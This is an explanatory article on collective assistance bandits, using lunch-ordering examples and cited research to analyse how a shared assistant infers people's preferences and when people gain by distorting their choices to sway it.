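# Collective assistance bandits: how people distort their choices to sway a shared assistant

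## The bandit model with one person and one assistant

A collective assistance bandit is a mathematical model of several people who share one machine assistant. The people choose repeatedly among a small set of options. The assistant watches their choices, infers what each person values, and then chooses on behalf of everyone. The model is part of research on how machines can learn what people want and, as in economics, on how people behave when they know that somebody is learning from them.

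Suppose an office buys a program that orders lunch for three colleagues, Ines, Tom and Ruth. For the first two weeks, each of them orders individually from a noodle shop, a curry house or a salad bar, and the program records their choices. From the third week on, it places one order for all three, and is programmed to pick the place that gives them the most enjoyment in total. Each order in the first two weeks therefore gets someone lunch and also provides evidence about where all three should eat for the rest of the year. During those two weeks, Ruth, who loves salad and can live with curry, may wonder whether to order what she feels like eating or what she wants the program to record.

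Whether Ruth gains by ordering something else, and how much Ines and Tom lose if she does, depends on the program's rule and on how much she cares about two weeks of lunches compared with a year of them. Most of the ideas needed to work this out already appear in a version with only Ruth and the program.

### Bandits and regret

In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options without knowing how good each one is. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, which are called "one-armed bandits" in casino slang. Each machine, or arm, pays out at random around an average the gambler doesn't know, and the gambler learns about an arm only by pulling it. To try an unfamiliar arm, the gambler must give up a pull of the arm that looks best so far.

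Regret measures how much payoff the gambler loses on average, over all the rounds, by not always pulling the best arm. Each pull of a worse arm adds the difference between the best arm's average payoff and that arm's average. If the best arm's average payoff is 0.7 and the other's is 0.5, a gambler who pulls the worse arm ten times in fifty rounds has a regret of 2.

Strategies are judged by how fast regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If a gambler keeps pulling bad arms a fixed share of the time, regret grows in proportion to T. With good strategies it grows only as the logarithm of T, and no strategy can do better than that on every bandit. The gambler has to keep retrying arms that look poor, though less and less often, to stay confident that they really are poor.

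### A payoff the assistant cannot see

The gambler both pulls the arms and feels the payoffs, but assistance separates these roles. In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows what it depends on. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this game as a replacement for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act, assumes that they act well, and infers their goals. They objected that the older method assumes the person behaves as if no machine were there. A person who knows about the machine can often do better by teaching it.

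In one example, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and the machine starts with no information about its value. The person first makes two items in any mix. The machine then makes ninety paperclips, ninety staples, or fifty of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if the person makes two staples, the machine infers that they prefer staples, possibly strongly, and makes ninety staples, worth 45.9 to them. If the person makes one of each, the machine infers that they are nearly indifferent and makes fifty of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.02 in the first step and gains 4.1 in the second.

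In the best equilibrium of this game, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. Someone acting alone would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The inference works because the machine takes the teaching into account, interpreting each action by comparing it with what the same person would have done with other preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) singles out this dependence of the machine's belief on the person's entire policy as a distinctive feature of assistance games.

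Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. A demonstration is a choice the person makes while the assistant is watching and learning. Instructive demonstrations left the assistant with lower regret than demonstrations by a person who simply went for the highest reward.

### The assistive bandit

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, put an assistance game on top of a bandit, and made the person ignorant too. The person in their model does not know the arms' payoffs in advance and has to discover them. A round goes like this:

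1. The person, who remembers every earlier pull and what it paid, suggests an arm.
2. The assistant, which has a record of all suggestions and all pulls, pulls an arm. It may pull the suggested one or override it.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and what it paid. The assistant sees no payoff.

The goal is low regret for the pair. The assistant seems badly placed to achieve this, because it must maximise something it never observes and can learn only from the suggestions.

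In the easy case, the person already knows what they like but sometimes slips. They suggest the best arm with some fixed probability and every other arm with a smaller one. The assistant can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues proved that the assistant's expected regret under this rule stays finite however long the game lasts. Each inferior arm contributes at most its payoff gap divided by (√f* − √f)², where f* is the probability that the person suggests the best arm and f is the probability that they suggest the inferior one. The regret stays finite because the chance of a wrong arm leading the count shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and a sum of exponentially shrinking terms converges. The logarithmic lower bound for ordinary bandits does not apply here because the person has already done the exploring.

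The noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality, is the usual way to describe a person who sometimes makes mistakes. It gives each arm a probability proportional to exp(β × payoff), where β, the rationality coefficient, measures how reliably the person picks better arms over worse ones. At β = 0 the person chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best arm approaches 1. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) describes this formula as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The formula also underlies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward inferred from people's comparisons of its outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that RLHF developers normally treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

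If Ruth's payoffs are 0.6 for salad, 0.3 for curry and 0.1 for noodles, then with β = 5 she orders salad about 77% of the time, curry 17% and noodles 6%. For a program that copies her most frequent choice, the bound of Chan and colleagues is then less than 2.7 in total, however many rounds are played. With β = 1 her choices are much more erratic and the bound rises to about 60, but it still doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

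Ruth's slips also show how much more she values one dish than another. The logarithm of the ratio between two dishes' frequencies, divided by β, equals the difference between their payoffs. If she orders salad 77% of the time and curry 17%, a program that knows β can calculate that salad is worth 0.3 more to her than curry. At β = 20 she orders salad 99.7% of the time and curry only about once in four hundred lunches. As she becomes more reliable, her choices reveal her favourite more clearly but reveal less about the dishes below it. This does no harm with one person, because the assistant only needs to know her favourite.

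#### A person who is still learning

Copying the most frequent suggestion can fail when the person is still learning. Someone who always suggests the arm with the best rewards so far might try the better arm once, have bad luck, and switch to the other arm. The assistant copies them, so neither of them goes back to the first arm. Chan and colleagues showed that with positive probability this pair settles on the wrong arm permanently. The assistant can fix this by occasionally pulling every arm on its own schedule, less and less often over time, so that the person sees the rewards from each one. If the person most often suggests the arm with the best record, the share of pulls that go to bad arms then falls to zero.

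An assistant can fix bad exploration, and the paper's oddest result concerns whether it can also turn a thoroughly bad learner into a good one. Suppose every pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. A person using win-stay-lose-shift suggests the same arm again after a 1 and a random different arm after a 0. This strategy does poorly when the person plays alone. If two arms have success rates of 80% and 40%, the player ends up choosing the worse arm in a quarter of all rounds and never improves. Compared with always choosing the better arm, the player loses an average of 0.1 reward per round, or about 100 over a thousand rounds.

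Although the person's suggestions are a poor guide to which arm to pull next, the assistant can infer every payoff from them. Suppose the assistant pulls arm 3. If the person then suggests arm 3 again, the pull paid 1. If the person suggests any other arm, it paid 0. The assistant can therefore run any bandit algorithm on these payoffs. With the best one, the pair achieves the same regret as an optimal gambler who sees the payoffs directly.

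Chan and colleagues generalised the point with a bound from information theory. To pull the best of N arms with an error probability of at most f, an assistant needs suggestions that carry at least (1 − f) log N − 1 bits of information about which arm is best. For sixteen arms and an error probability of one in ten, that is 2.6 bits. The bound does not depend on how sensible the suggestions are as choices.

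They then tested this in simulation, with four arms and 50 rounds, drawing each arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 uniformly between 0 and 1. They trained a separate neural network to assist each of several strategies a person might follow. Over 100,000 runs, the win-stay-lose-shift player had an average regret of 3.5 with assistance. The best strategy without an assistant, a near-optimal method called the Gittins index, had 3.2, and they attribute the remaining gap to imperfect training. The benefit depended on training the assistant for the right kind of person. An assistant trained for the win-stay-lose-shift player raised that player's total reward by 3.75, but one trained for a person who already knows their own preferences lowered it by about 2. Across twelve strategies, those whose early suggestions carried more information about the best arm tended to have lower regret with assistance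 (a correlation of −0.82).

None of this work involved human participants, and it would be surprising if anyone played pure win-stay-lose-shift. The result also depends on the assistant being able to override a bad suggestion, so that the person loses nothing by making one. When Chan and colleagues changed the rules so that the assistant could observe a choice only by letting it go ahead, win-stay-lose-shift became much less appealing, because the person could report a disappointing arm only by having another arm pulled at random.

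Still, in both models, even a lone person may have reason to choose an arm with a lower immediate payoff in order to inform the assistant. But they have no reason to mislead it, because the assistant uses its beliefs to earn them a payoff, and a false belief about their preferences can only lead it to a worse arm.

### The one-person theory in 2026

Earlier theory described what an ideal person and an ideal assistant would do together, but not how two separate learners could get there in reasonable time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gave the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. The person's preference can change from round to round. The person sees it and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the payoff. The algorithms are compared with the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight,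 one for the person and one for the assistant. They earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what that pair would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows like T to the power 3/4. If the person and assistant can agree on a codebook beforehand, the shortfall grows only like the square root of T.

No efficient method can guarantee more than the 63%, unless two complexity classes that theorists believe to be different are the same. A person with ten possible actions can trigger at most ten different responses from the assistant. When there are thousands of possible preferences, choosing the ten responses that together satisfy as many of them as possible is a well-known covering problem, and doing better than 63% on it is intractable. The problem is hard even though the person and the assistant want exactly the same thing.

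This does not settle the problem that Chan and colleagues posed. The assistant in the 2026 algorithms sees the payoff after each round, while the assistant in their problem never sees it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also list long interactions under one fixed preference among the extensions still to be done.

Two other papers study what an observer can learn from pulls alone. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use the example of a film recommender whose user is still discovering which genres they enjoy. If the observer knows only that the user's average regret is vanishing, it can learn at most which option is best, and no method can recover in general how much better that option is. If the user follows the noisy-choice model with an improving estimate of their own payoffs, the choice frequencies do reveal how large the payoffs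 are, given a fixed total. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) imagine watching a friend at the slot machines without seeing what the machines pay. They aim to recover the friend's current beliefs about the gaps between machines, which may be wrong, and show that the reconstruction becomes unstable as the friend settles on one machine, the same problem as with Ruth at β = 20.

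Practical work has moved faster than the proofs. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. There were more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier studies. Real players needed fewer actions to finish a house with the assistant's help, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. The study is also evidence against the noisy-choice model as a description of people. A simulated player trained along similar lines predicted real players' moves far worse than one that imitated recorded play, and it built much faster than real people do. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the assistance game to language-model assistants, where the hidden payoff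 is what the user intends.

### Adding people

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that it would be interesting to extend their game to a group of people with competing objectives. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) did this with the "multi-principal bandit apprentice", the published model behind the lunch program. A principal is someone an agent acts for. The model has N people and M arms, and each arm gives each person a fixed payoff between 0 and 1. People know their own payoffs, but the assistant doesn't know anyone's. In each round, the assistant either pulls an arm itself or chooses one person to pull an arm. When a person pulls, the assistant sees which arm they chose but not the payoff they received.

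The assistant tries to maximize welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs from an arm. (Fickinger and colleagues use the average, which ranks the arms in the same order.) Regret is now the welfare lost compared with always pulling the best arm for the group, counted over all rounds, including the rounds when people choose. Letting people pull for longer therefore gives the assistant more evidence but also adds regret.

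Each person's payoffs must add up to 1. This keeps anyone from counting for more than the others simply by having bigger numbers, but it is a substantive assumption. Someone who cares passionately about lunch and someone who barely notices it get the same total to distribute. For the three colleagues the payoffs might look like this:

| | Noodles | Curry | Salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
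| Tom | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ruth | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Welfare | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

The program should order noodles. But if it wrongly inferred that Ruth values only salad, it would assign salad a value of 1.5 and noodles 1.1, and order salad. So when there are several people, someone can gain from the program's error.

The model differs from that of Chan and colleagues in two further ways. First, people know their payoffs from the start, so they have nothing to explore and pull an arm only to earn a payoff and to send a signal. Second, the pull is actually carried out, so a person who picks an arm to send a signal receives that arm's payoff.

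An honest choice is the one a person would make if no assistant were learning from it. Someone who knows their payoffs and makes no mistakes would choose their favourite arm. "Honest" describes behaviour here and isn't praise. The person who made one paperclip and one staple at θ = 0.49 was not choosing honestly, but those choices gave the assistant better information.

The own-choice weight, w, says how much a person's payoff from their own pulls counts relative to the payoff from the assistant's action. A person's total is

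w × (payoff from own pulls) + (payoff from the assistant's action).

If Ruth orders for herself on ten days and the program then orders for two hundred, and every day matters equally to her, w is 10/200, or 0.05. At that weight, wasting one of her own lunches matters little. If the program ordered for only one day after her ten, w would be 10.

The sources use some of the same symbols for different things. In the July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues give a person's own pulls the weight α and the assistant's action the weight 1 − α, so w equals α/(1 − α), and they use β for the rationality coefficient. In the December sequel, which has the same main title, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) use β for the weight on a person's own choices. M is the number of arms in the July paper but the largest possible payoff in most of the December paper. Below,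 β always means reliability and w always means the weight on one's own choices.

A dominant strategy is a way of playing that is at least as good for a person as any other, whatever the others do. A rule for turning pulls into the assistant's action is strategyproof if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone. The July paper mostly uses a broader term, "straightforward", for a rule that gives everyone some dominant strategy, honest or not. The term comes from Allan Gibbard, who proved that hardly any voting rule is straightforward. A rule that made it best for each person to pull their second favourite arm, whatever the others did, would be straightforward but not strategyproof.

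When Ruth is the only person ordering, a program that copies her most frequent order is strategyproof, because ordering salad gets her salad today and for the rest of the year. When Ines and Tom order too, her best order may depend on theirs, and how far she is willing to depart from salad depends on w.

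## Two people who hide a compromise from the assistant

The simplest case in which people gain by misleading a shared assistant has only two of them. Suppose Ana and Ben order from the same three places, under the same kind of program as Ines, Tom and Ruth, and have these payoffs:

| | Noodles (arm 1) | Curry (arm 2) | Salad (arm 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
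| Welfare | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Curry is the best choice for the pair, although it is second-best for each of them. Fickinger and colleagues gave this preference profile as an example in a footnote to their December 2020 paper, but did not work out how the two people would behave. The calculations about Ana and Ben below apply their model and are not results from their papers.

### The loss when both choose honestly

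Suppose first that Ana and Ben never make mistakes and ignore the program. Ana orders noodles every day and Ben orders salad. An explore-then-commit assistant lets people pull arms for a set number of rounds, then pulls the same arm in every later round. However long it waits, it sees only noodles from Ana and only salad from Ben, so it commits to one of those. Welfare is 0.6 per round instead of 0.8, both before and after it commits. Regret reaches 50 after 250 rounds and 100 after 500.

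In their July paper, Fickinger and colleagues stated two theorems about this kind of assistant. Both apply in the limit where people's rationality coefficient β goes to infinity, so that they stop making mistakes. With one person, regret is zero whatever the payoffs, because that person's favourite arm is also the best one for the "group", and even the exploring rounds add no regret. With several people, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for some payoffs, including those of Ana and Ben.

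A cleverer assistant would not solve the problem. Imagine another pair with payoffs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), who get nothing from curry. They order exactly as Ana and Ben do, so any assistant must treat the two pairs alike. If curry makes up a share p of all rounds, Ana and Ben lose an average of 0.2 × (1 − p) per round and the other pair loses p. The larger of these two losses is smallest when p = 1/6, where each pair loses an average of a sixth of a unit of welfare per round, however many rounds they play.

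With more people and more options, the loss can be far larger. A rule's welfare ratio is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare the rule achieves, in the worst case. For Ana and Ben's payoffs alone, it is 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. In *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) studied people who each cast one vote and have payoffs that add up to 1, as Ana and Ben do. If everyone votes for their favourite among M options and the most popular option wins, the ratio is at most M². Caragiannis and Procaccia proved that no other fixed way of turning payoffs into a vote gives a ratio that grows more slowly than M².

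An office of 101 people choosing among eleven lunch places shows how this happens. Ninety of them form nine groups of ten. Each group has its own favourite place, worth just over 0.5 to its members, and all ninety value the curry house at just under 0.5. The other eleven people hardly care where they eat. They value every place at about 1/11, but slightly prefer a tenth place that nobody else likes. That place wins with eleven votes, while each group's favourite gets ten and the curry house gets none. The total welfare from the winning place is about 1, compared with about 46 from the curry house.

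Caragiannis and Procaccia also found a remedy for people who are willing to cooperate. Each person votes for an option with probability equal to its payoff. Ana would then order noodles 60% of the time and curry 40%, and Ben would do the same with salad and curry. Over a hundred days the expected counts are 60 for noodles, 80 for curry and 60 for salad, in exact proportion to welfare. The method needs many votes to average out the randomness, but repeated orders from two people work as well as single votes from a crowd. Caragiannis and Procaccia had centrally designed machines in mind, such as Mars rovers with little bandwidth, which vote as their designers instruct. Ana, however, would have to accept lunches worth 0.52 to her on average instead of 0.6.

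### What mistakes reveal

People who sometimes choose by mistake unintentionally reveal their second choices. In the noisy-choice model with β = 5, Ana orders noodles, curry and salad about 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. As with Ruth, the program can calculate from these frequencies that noodles are worth 0.2 more to her than curry, and curry 0.4 more than salad. Since her payoffs add up to 1, they must be 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The program can calculate Ben's payoffs the same way, add the two sets together and order curry.

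The assistant has to do this arithmetic. If it only counted orders, as the successful one-person rule of Chan and colleagues does, it would count about 74 for noodles, 52 for curry and 74 for salad in a hundred days, and would wrongly choose noodles or salad. Counting orders leads it to curry only when β is below about 2.4, because the pair then slip so often that curry, their shared second choice, gets more orders than either favourite.

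In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) found a similar pattern in large elections where each voter submits one noisy ranking. Their voters' payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and need not add up to 1. At β = 5 and with 150 or more options, counting only first choices can produce a welfare ratio of about 73. The Borda and Copeland rules, which use the whole ranking, keep the ratio to about 5 however many options there are. Borda gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot, while Copeland picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests.

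The lunch program has an advantage over such elections because it receives many choices from each person and can identify who made them. Many noisy comparisons from one person would reveal that person's payoffs, as Ana's orders do. But Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that if each person contributes a single comparison to a common pool, no rule can guarantee a welfare ratio below about β/2, or about 2.5 at β = 5. This is because the pool mixes people with different payoffs, and different mixtures can produce the same comparisons.

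*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) covers the more general case of people who make a sequence of decisions. Someone who always acts optimally reveals their rewards only up to changes that leave the same actions optimal. The choices of a noisy chooser with a known β narrow down the rewards much further. In a bandit, they determine the rewards up to a constant added to every arm, and the requirement that payoffs add up to 1 fixes that constant. *Human irrationality* (2021) extends this to other departures from rationality and finds that an irrational person can reveal more about their rewards than a perfectly rational one, provided the observer has the right model of the irrationality.

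### Hiding the second choice

Ana can distort the program's inference by ordering noodles every day and never curry. The payoffs that best explain her record are then (1, 0, 0). The program adds these to Ben's (0, 0.4, 0.6) and gets 1.0 for noodles, 0.4 for curry and 0.6 for salad. It orders noodles, so Ana gets 0.6 a day instead of 0.4 and Ben gets nothing.

She doesn't have to go that far, because the program switches to noodles once her orders look like those of someone who values noodles at more than 0.7 and curry at less than 0.3. At β = 5, that means ordering curry on fewer than about 12% of days instead of 26%. Ordering noodles every day wouldn't look suspicious either, because a person whose payoffs really were (1, 0, 0) would order noodles 98.7% of the time and have about a one in four chance of ordering nothing else for a hundred days.

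Ben can do the same with salad. If both hide their liking for curry, noodles and salad tie at 1.0 and the program has to pick one at random. Each then gets 0.6 half the time. These are their average payoffs per round once the program is ordering, with Ana's first:

| | Ben lets his liking for curry show | Ben hides it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana lets her liking for curry show** | 0.4, 0.4 | 0, 0.6 |
| **Ana hides it** | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

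Ana does better by hiding, whether or not Ben does. She gets 0.6 instead of 0.4 if he is open about curry, and 0.3 instead of 0 if he isn't. Ben is in the same position, so both hide and get 0.3 each. If both were open, they would get 0.4 each, so hiding reduces their total welfare by a quarter. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leaves both worse off than if neither had made it.

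The program would do better to ignore their orders. If it picked one of the three places at random, average welfare would be 0.67, compared with 0.6 when it analyses the choices of two people who hide a compromise. *Human irrationality* similarly warns that treating people's systematic bias as random noise can lead to worse results than skipping the inference and relying on prior beliefs.

#### Whether hiding costs anything

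Lying in a bandit usually lowers a person's own reward, because they get only what the arm they pull gives them, but hiding a second choice is an exception. Ana's lunches are worth about 0.53 on average when she chooses honestly at β = 5, slips included, and 0.6 when she orders noodles every day. Ordering only noodles benefits her both while the program is learning and after it takes over.

The July paper's measure of truthfulness does not detect this. Fickinger and colleagues define it as the share of a person's pulls that go to one of their best arms. Ana scores a perfect 1 when she hides curry and only 0.71 when she lets it show. The definition suits their purpose of detecting people who pull an arm they like less in order to sway the assistant. Doing so can benefit them when there are three people. With two people and an assistant that adds up inferred payoffs, neither can do better than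 always ordering their favourite.

Ordering noodles every day would be better for Ana, but she sometimes slips, presumably because avoiding slips takes attention. The program gives her a new reason to make that effort. Suppose she orders for a hundred days and the program then orders for two hundred. If Ben is open, hiding gains her 40 from the program's orders and about 7 from her own. Hiding is therefore worthwhile unless the effort outweighs a gain of 0.47 for each lunch she orders, which is more than a whole curry is worth to her. If she slips however hard she tries, she cannot hide completely, and some of the evidence about curry still reaches the program.

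The answer also depends on what the noise represents. As Alipour and Goyal explain, the noisy-choice formula describes someone who adds a random amount to each option's payoff and then picks the highest total. If the random amounts are errors of perception, Ana gains 0.07 per lunch by ignoring them. If they are real moods, she enjoys curry more on some days. Honest ordering then gives her an average of about 0.67, compared with 0.6 for noodles every day, so hiding lowers her average payoff by 0.07 per lunch. The 2020 papers give each person fixed payoffs, which fits the first interpretation, but the second seems at least as plausible for real lunches.

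#### Larger groups

One person has less influence in a crowd. Suppose a hundred people have Ana's payoffs and a hundred have Ben's. If all of them choose honestly, the program infers totals of 60 for noodles, 80 for curry and 60 for salad. One noodle lover who hides curry moves these totals by 0.4, too little to change the decision. If no salad lovers hide curry, 26 noodle lovers must hide it to change the decision.

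This may help explain a mixed result about people who report their payoffs as numbers. Bhaskar and Ghosh (2018), in *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms*, studied the rule that picks the option with the highest reported total. People can gain by misreporting their payoffs, and in some equilibria the loss of welfare has no upper limit. But natural dynamics lead to equilibria where welfare is close to the best possible. In a crowd like this one, where everyone starts out honest, no individual has any reason to change their report.

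Unlike a report, an order also affects what the person gets for lunch. A noodle lover in the crowd therefore still gets better lunches by avoiding slips (assuming slips are errors), even though their record makes no difference to the program. If enough people become more careful for that reason alone, the evidence about curry disappears without anyone trying to hide it.

### An assistant that expects people to hide

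So far the program has taken the record at face value. A Bayesian assistant, which starts with a probability for every possible set of payoffs and updates those probabilities on the evidence, could allow for hiding. It would expect someone who likes noodles best to order only noodles, however much they like curry, so it would conclude from Ana's record only that noodles are her favourite.

This correction makes the program less gullible, but it does not lead it to the compromise. Suppose it starts out treating all payoffs that add up to 1 as equally likely. The average payoff of a person's favourite among three arms is then (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 11/18. The remaining 7/18 is shared equally between the other two arms, about which the program knows nothing, so each is worth 7/36 on average. For a noodle lover and a salad lover, the expected totals are:

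- noodles: 11/18 + 7/36 = 29/36, or about 0.81
- curry: 7/36 + 7/36 = 14/36, or about 0.39
- salad: 7/36 + 11/18 = 29/36, or about 0.81

The program therefore never orders curry for two people who hide in this way. Learning both full rankings would not change its choice, because a middle-ranked arm is worth 5/18 on average and a bottom-ranked one 2/18, so noodles are worth 13/18 in total and curry 10/18.

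Given its starting beliefs, the program is right to pass over curry. Curry is the best choice for only 5 in 144 (about 3.5%) of all pairs with these two favourites, and for 5 in 36 (about 14%) of those pairs in which both people rank it second. Ana and Ben do badly because they are an unusual pair. A designer who expected people to like compromises could give the program different starting beliefs, so that it ordered curry whenever two favourites differed. That would suit Ana and Ben, but it would leave the pair with payoffs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) with nothing.

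The program has no way to learn how strong people's preferences are when they have reason to exaggerate them. Börgers and Postl studied this problem in *Efficient compromising* (2009), using the example of two partners choosing among an Italian, an English and a Chinese restaurant. One partner ranks them in that order and the other in reverse, and both know this. The only private information is how much each likes the English restaurant, on a scale where their favourite is worth 1 and their least favourite 0. If the partners count equally, the English restaurant, which is the compromise, is best when these two values add up to more than 1. On this scale Ana and Ben both value curry at 2/3, so they should have it.

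Börgers and Postl proved that, if every value between 0 and 1 is possible, no rule can both pick the best restaurant every time and make honesty each partner's best policy when the other is honest. Their model excludes payments between the partners, since couples rarely pay each other when choosing a restaurant. Without payments, a rule that keeps partners honest has to lower a partner's chance of getting their favourite when that partner's report raises the chance of the compromise. If it lowered only the chance of the restaurant they liked least, they would overstate how much they liked the compromise.

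A simple version would work for Ana and Ben. The program privately asks each of them whether they would accept curry. If both say yes, it orders curry. Otherwise, it tosses a coin between noodles and salad. If Ben says no, Ana's answer makes no difference. If he says yes, she is choosing between curry, worth 0.4, and a coin toss worth 0.3 on average, so she should say yes. The same reasoning applies to Ben. To get the compromise, each gives up a half chance of their favourite.

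This rule misses some good compromises. If one partner values the middle restaurant at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the total is above 1 but the second partner refuses. If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely for each partner, a coin toss between the favourites gives an average total of 1, perfect knowledge of both values would give 7/6, and the consent rule gives 9/8, which is three quarters of the possible gain. Börgers and Postl searched numerically for the best honest rules and found the remaining loss "surprisingly small". The poor outcome for Ana and Ben is therefore due in large part to how the program decides. It maximises the sum of the payoffs it infers, so neither of them loses anything by appearing to care only about their favourite.

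### Two kinds of loss

Ana and Ben can lose the compromise in two ways. An informational loss is the welfare a group misses because even honest choices do not carry enough information. A strategic loss is the further welfare it misses when people choose in order to sway the assistant.

If Ana and Ben never slip, the whole loss of 0.2 per round is informational. Neither is misleading anyone, so rewarding honesty would change nothing. If they slip at β = 5, their honest orders would eventually lead the program to curry, so the loss from hiding is entirely strategic. The program cannot distinguish these cases, because in both Ana orders noodles and Ben orders salad every day.

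The two losses need different remedies. If Ana and Ben ordered at random in proportion to their payoffs, they would remove the informational loss, but each of them gains by going back to their favourite. The consent rule fixes both losses for this pair, because the assistant asks them directly about curry and their best answer is the honest one. With fixed payoffs, raising the own-choice weight w would remove neither loss, because the more Ana cares about her own lunches, the more reason she has to order noodles every day.

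## Three people voting by pulling arms

When three people share an assistant, one of them may gain by pulling an arm other than their favourite. The simplest assistant that allows this treats pulls as votes. Each person pulls one of three arms once, and the assistant then pulls the arm with the most pulls, or picks one at random if each arm has one pull. Voting theorists call this plurality rule, and Fickinger and colleagues used it in both of their 2020 papers to measure how many people could gain by distorting their choices.

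Counting pulls is a sensible rule for an assistant with very little information. If it starts from the same beliefs as Ana and Ben's Bayesian assistant, it values an arm at 11/18 for each person who pulls it and 7/36 for each person who doesn't, so the arm with the most pulls has the highest expected welfare.

### When the second-best arm is the better pull

Take a person whose favourite arm is worth a, whose second choice is worth b and whose last choice is worth c, with a + b + c = 1. Their best pull depends on what the other two people do:

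- If the other two pull the same arm, that arm wins whatever this person does.
- If exactly one of them pulls this person's favourite, pulling it too makes it win.
- If they split over this person's second and last choices, pulling the favourite produces a three-way tie, worth (a + b + c)/3, or 1/3, on average. Pulling the second choice makes it win, which is worth b.

If people get no reward from their own pulls, a person gains by distorting their choice only when the other two split between that person's second and last choices, and only if the second choice is worth more than 1/3 to that person.

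If their own pull also gets them lunch, switching to the second choice costs them w × (a − b). They then gain only if

b − 1/3 > w × (a − b).

Asha, for example, values noodles at 0.5, curry at 0.4 and salad at 0.1. If one colleague chooses curry and the other chooses salad, then by switching from noodles to curry she gains 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.067, from the assistant's order and loses 0.1 × w on her own lunch. She switches if w is below 2/3.

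Of the three colleagues in the earlier lunch example, only Tom values his second choice at more than 1/3. He values salad at 0.4 and would have reason to order it if Ines and Ruth split over curry and salad. But Ines orders noodles, so Tom can get noodles, his favourite, by ordering them too. Noodles are also the best choice for the group.

### How many people could gain

Each possible set of payoffs is a point in a triangle. The corners represent people who value only one arm, and the centre represents someone who values all three at 1/3. Lines from each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side divide the triangle into six equal pieces, one for each ranking of the arms.

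The piece for people who rank noodles first, curry second and salad last has its corners at the centre, at (1, 0, 0) and at (1/2, 1/2, 0). The boundary between those who would distort and those who wouldn't is the straight line b − 1/3 = w × (a − b). It passes through the centre, where both sides are zero. On the outer side of the piece, salad is worth nothing, so a = 1 − b, and the boundary meets that side at

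b = (1 + 3w) / (3(1 + 2w)).

Along this side, b rises from 0 at the corner to 1/2 at the midpoint. The people who would distort lie between the boundary and the midpoint, and they make up a share 1 − 2b of the piece. Putting in the value of b gives

share = 1 / (3(1 + 2w)).

The share is the same in the other five pieces, so it is also the share of the whole triangle. It falls from 1/3 at w = 0 to about 30% at w = 0.05, 1/9 at w = 1 (where a person's own pull gives as much reward as the assistant's action), and 1.6% at w = 10.

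The two papers by Fickinger and colleagues report these shares differently. The December version gives 1/3 at w = 0 and 1/9 at w = 1, which matches the calculation. The July version gives 1/9 as the share of payoffs that a person could exploit by announcing a choice but not by demonstrating it. That share is 1/3 − 1/9 = 2/9. The July figure is probably a slip, since 1/9 is the share that people can still exploit when their pulls earn rewards.

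#### How often the chance arises

In these papers, a "manipulable profile" is one person's set of payoffs for which some combination of the others' pulls would make distortion worthwhile, though that combination may be rare. Suppose three people's payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly from the triangle, and two of them choose honestly. The probability that one of those two pulls the third person's second choice and the other pulls the third person's last choice is 2/9. The third person therefore gains by distorting in 2/27 of cases (about 7%) at w = 0 and in about 2.5% at w = 1. The chance that at least one of the three could gain, if the others stay honest, is about 16% at w = 0 and 7% at w = 1.

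The person also has to know or guess what the others will do. In the July model, people can base their pulls on the record of earlier ones, so whoever pulls last knows whether the others have split. Someone who pulls first has to guess. If Asha switches to curry and one of the others pulls her favourite, she loses 0.1 if the third person pulls curry and about 0.167 if the third person pulls salad. If the others split over curry and salad, she gains only 0.067. She should switch only if she thinks that split is more than four times as likely as each of the other two.

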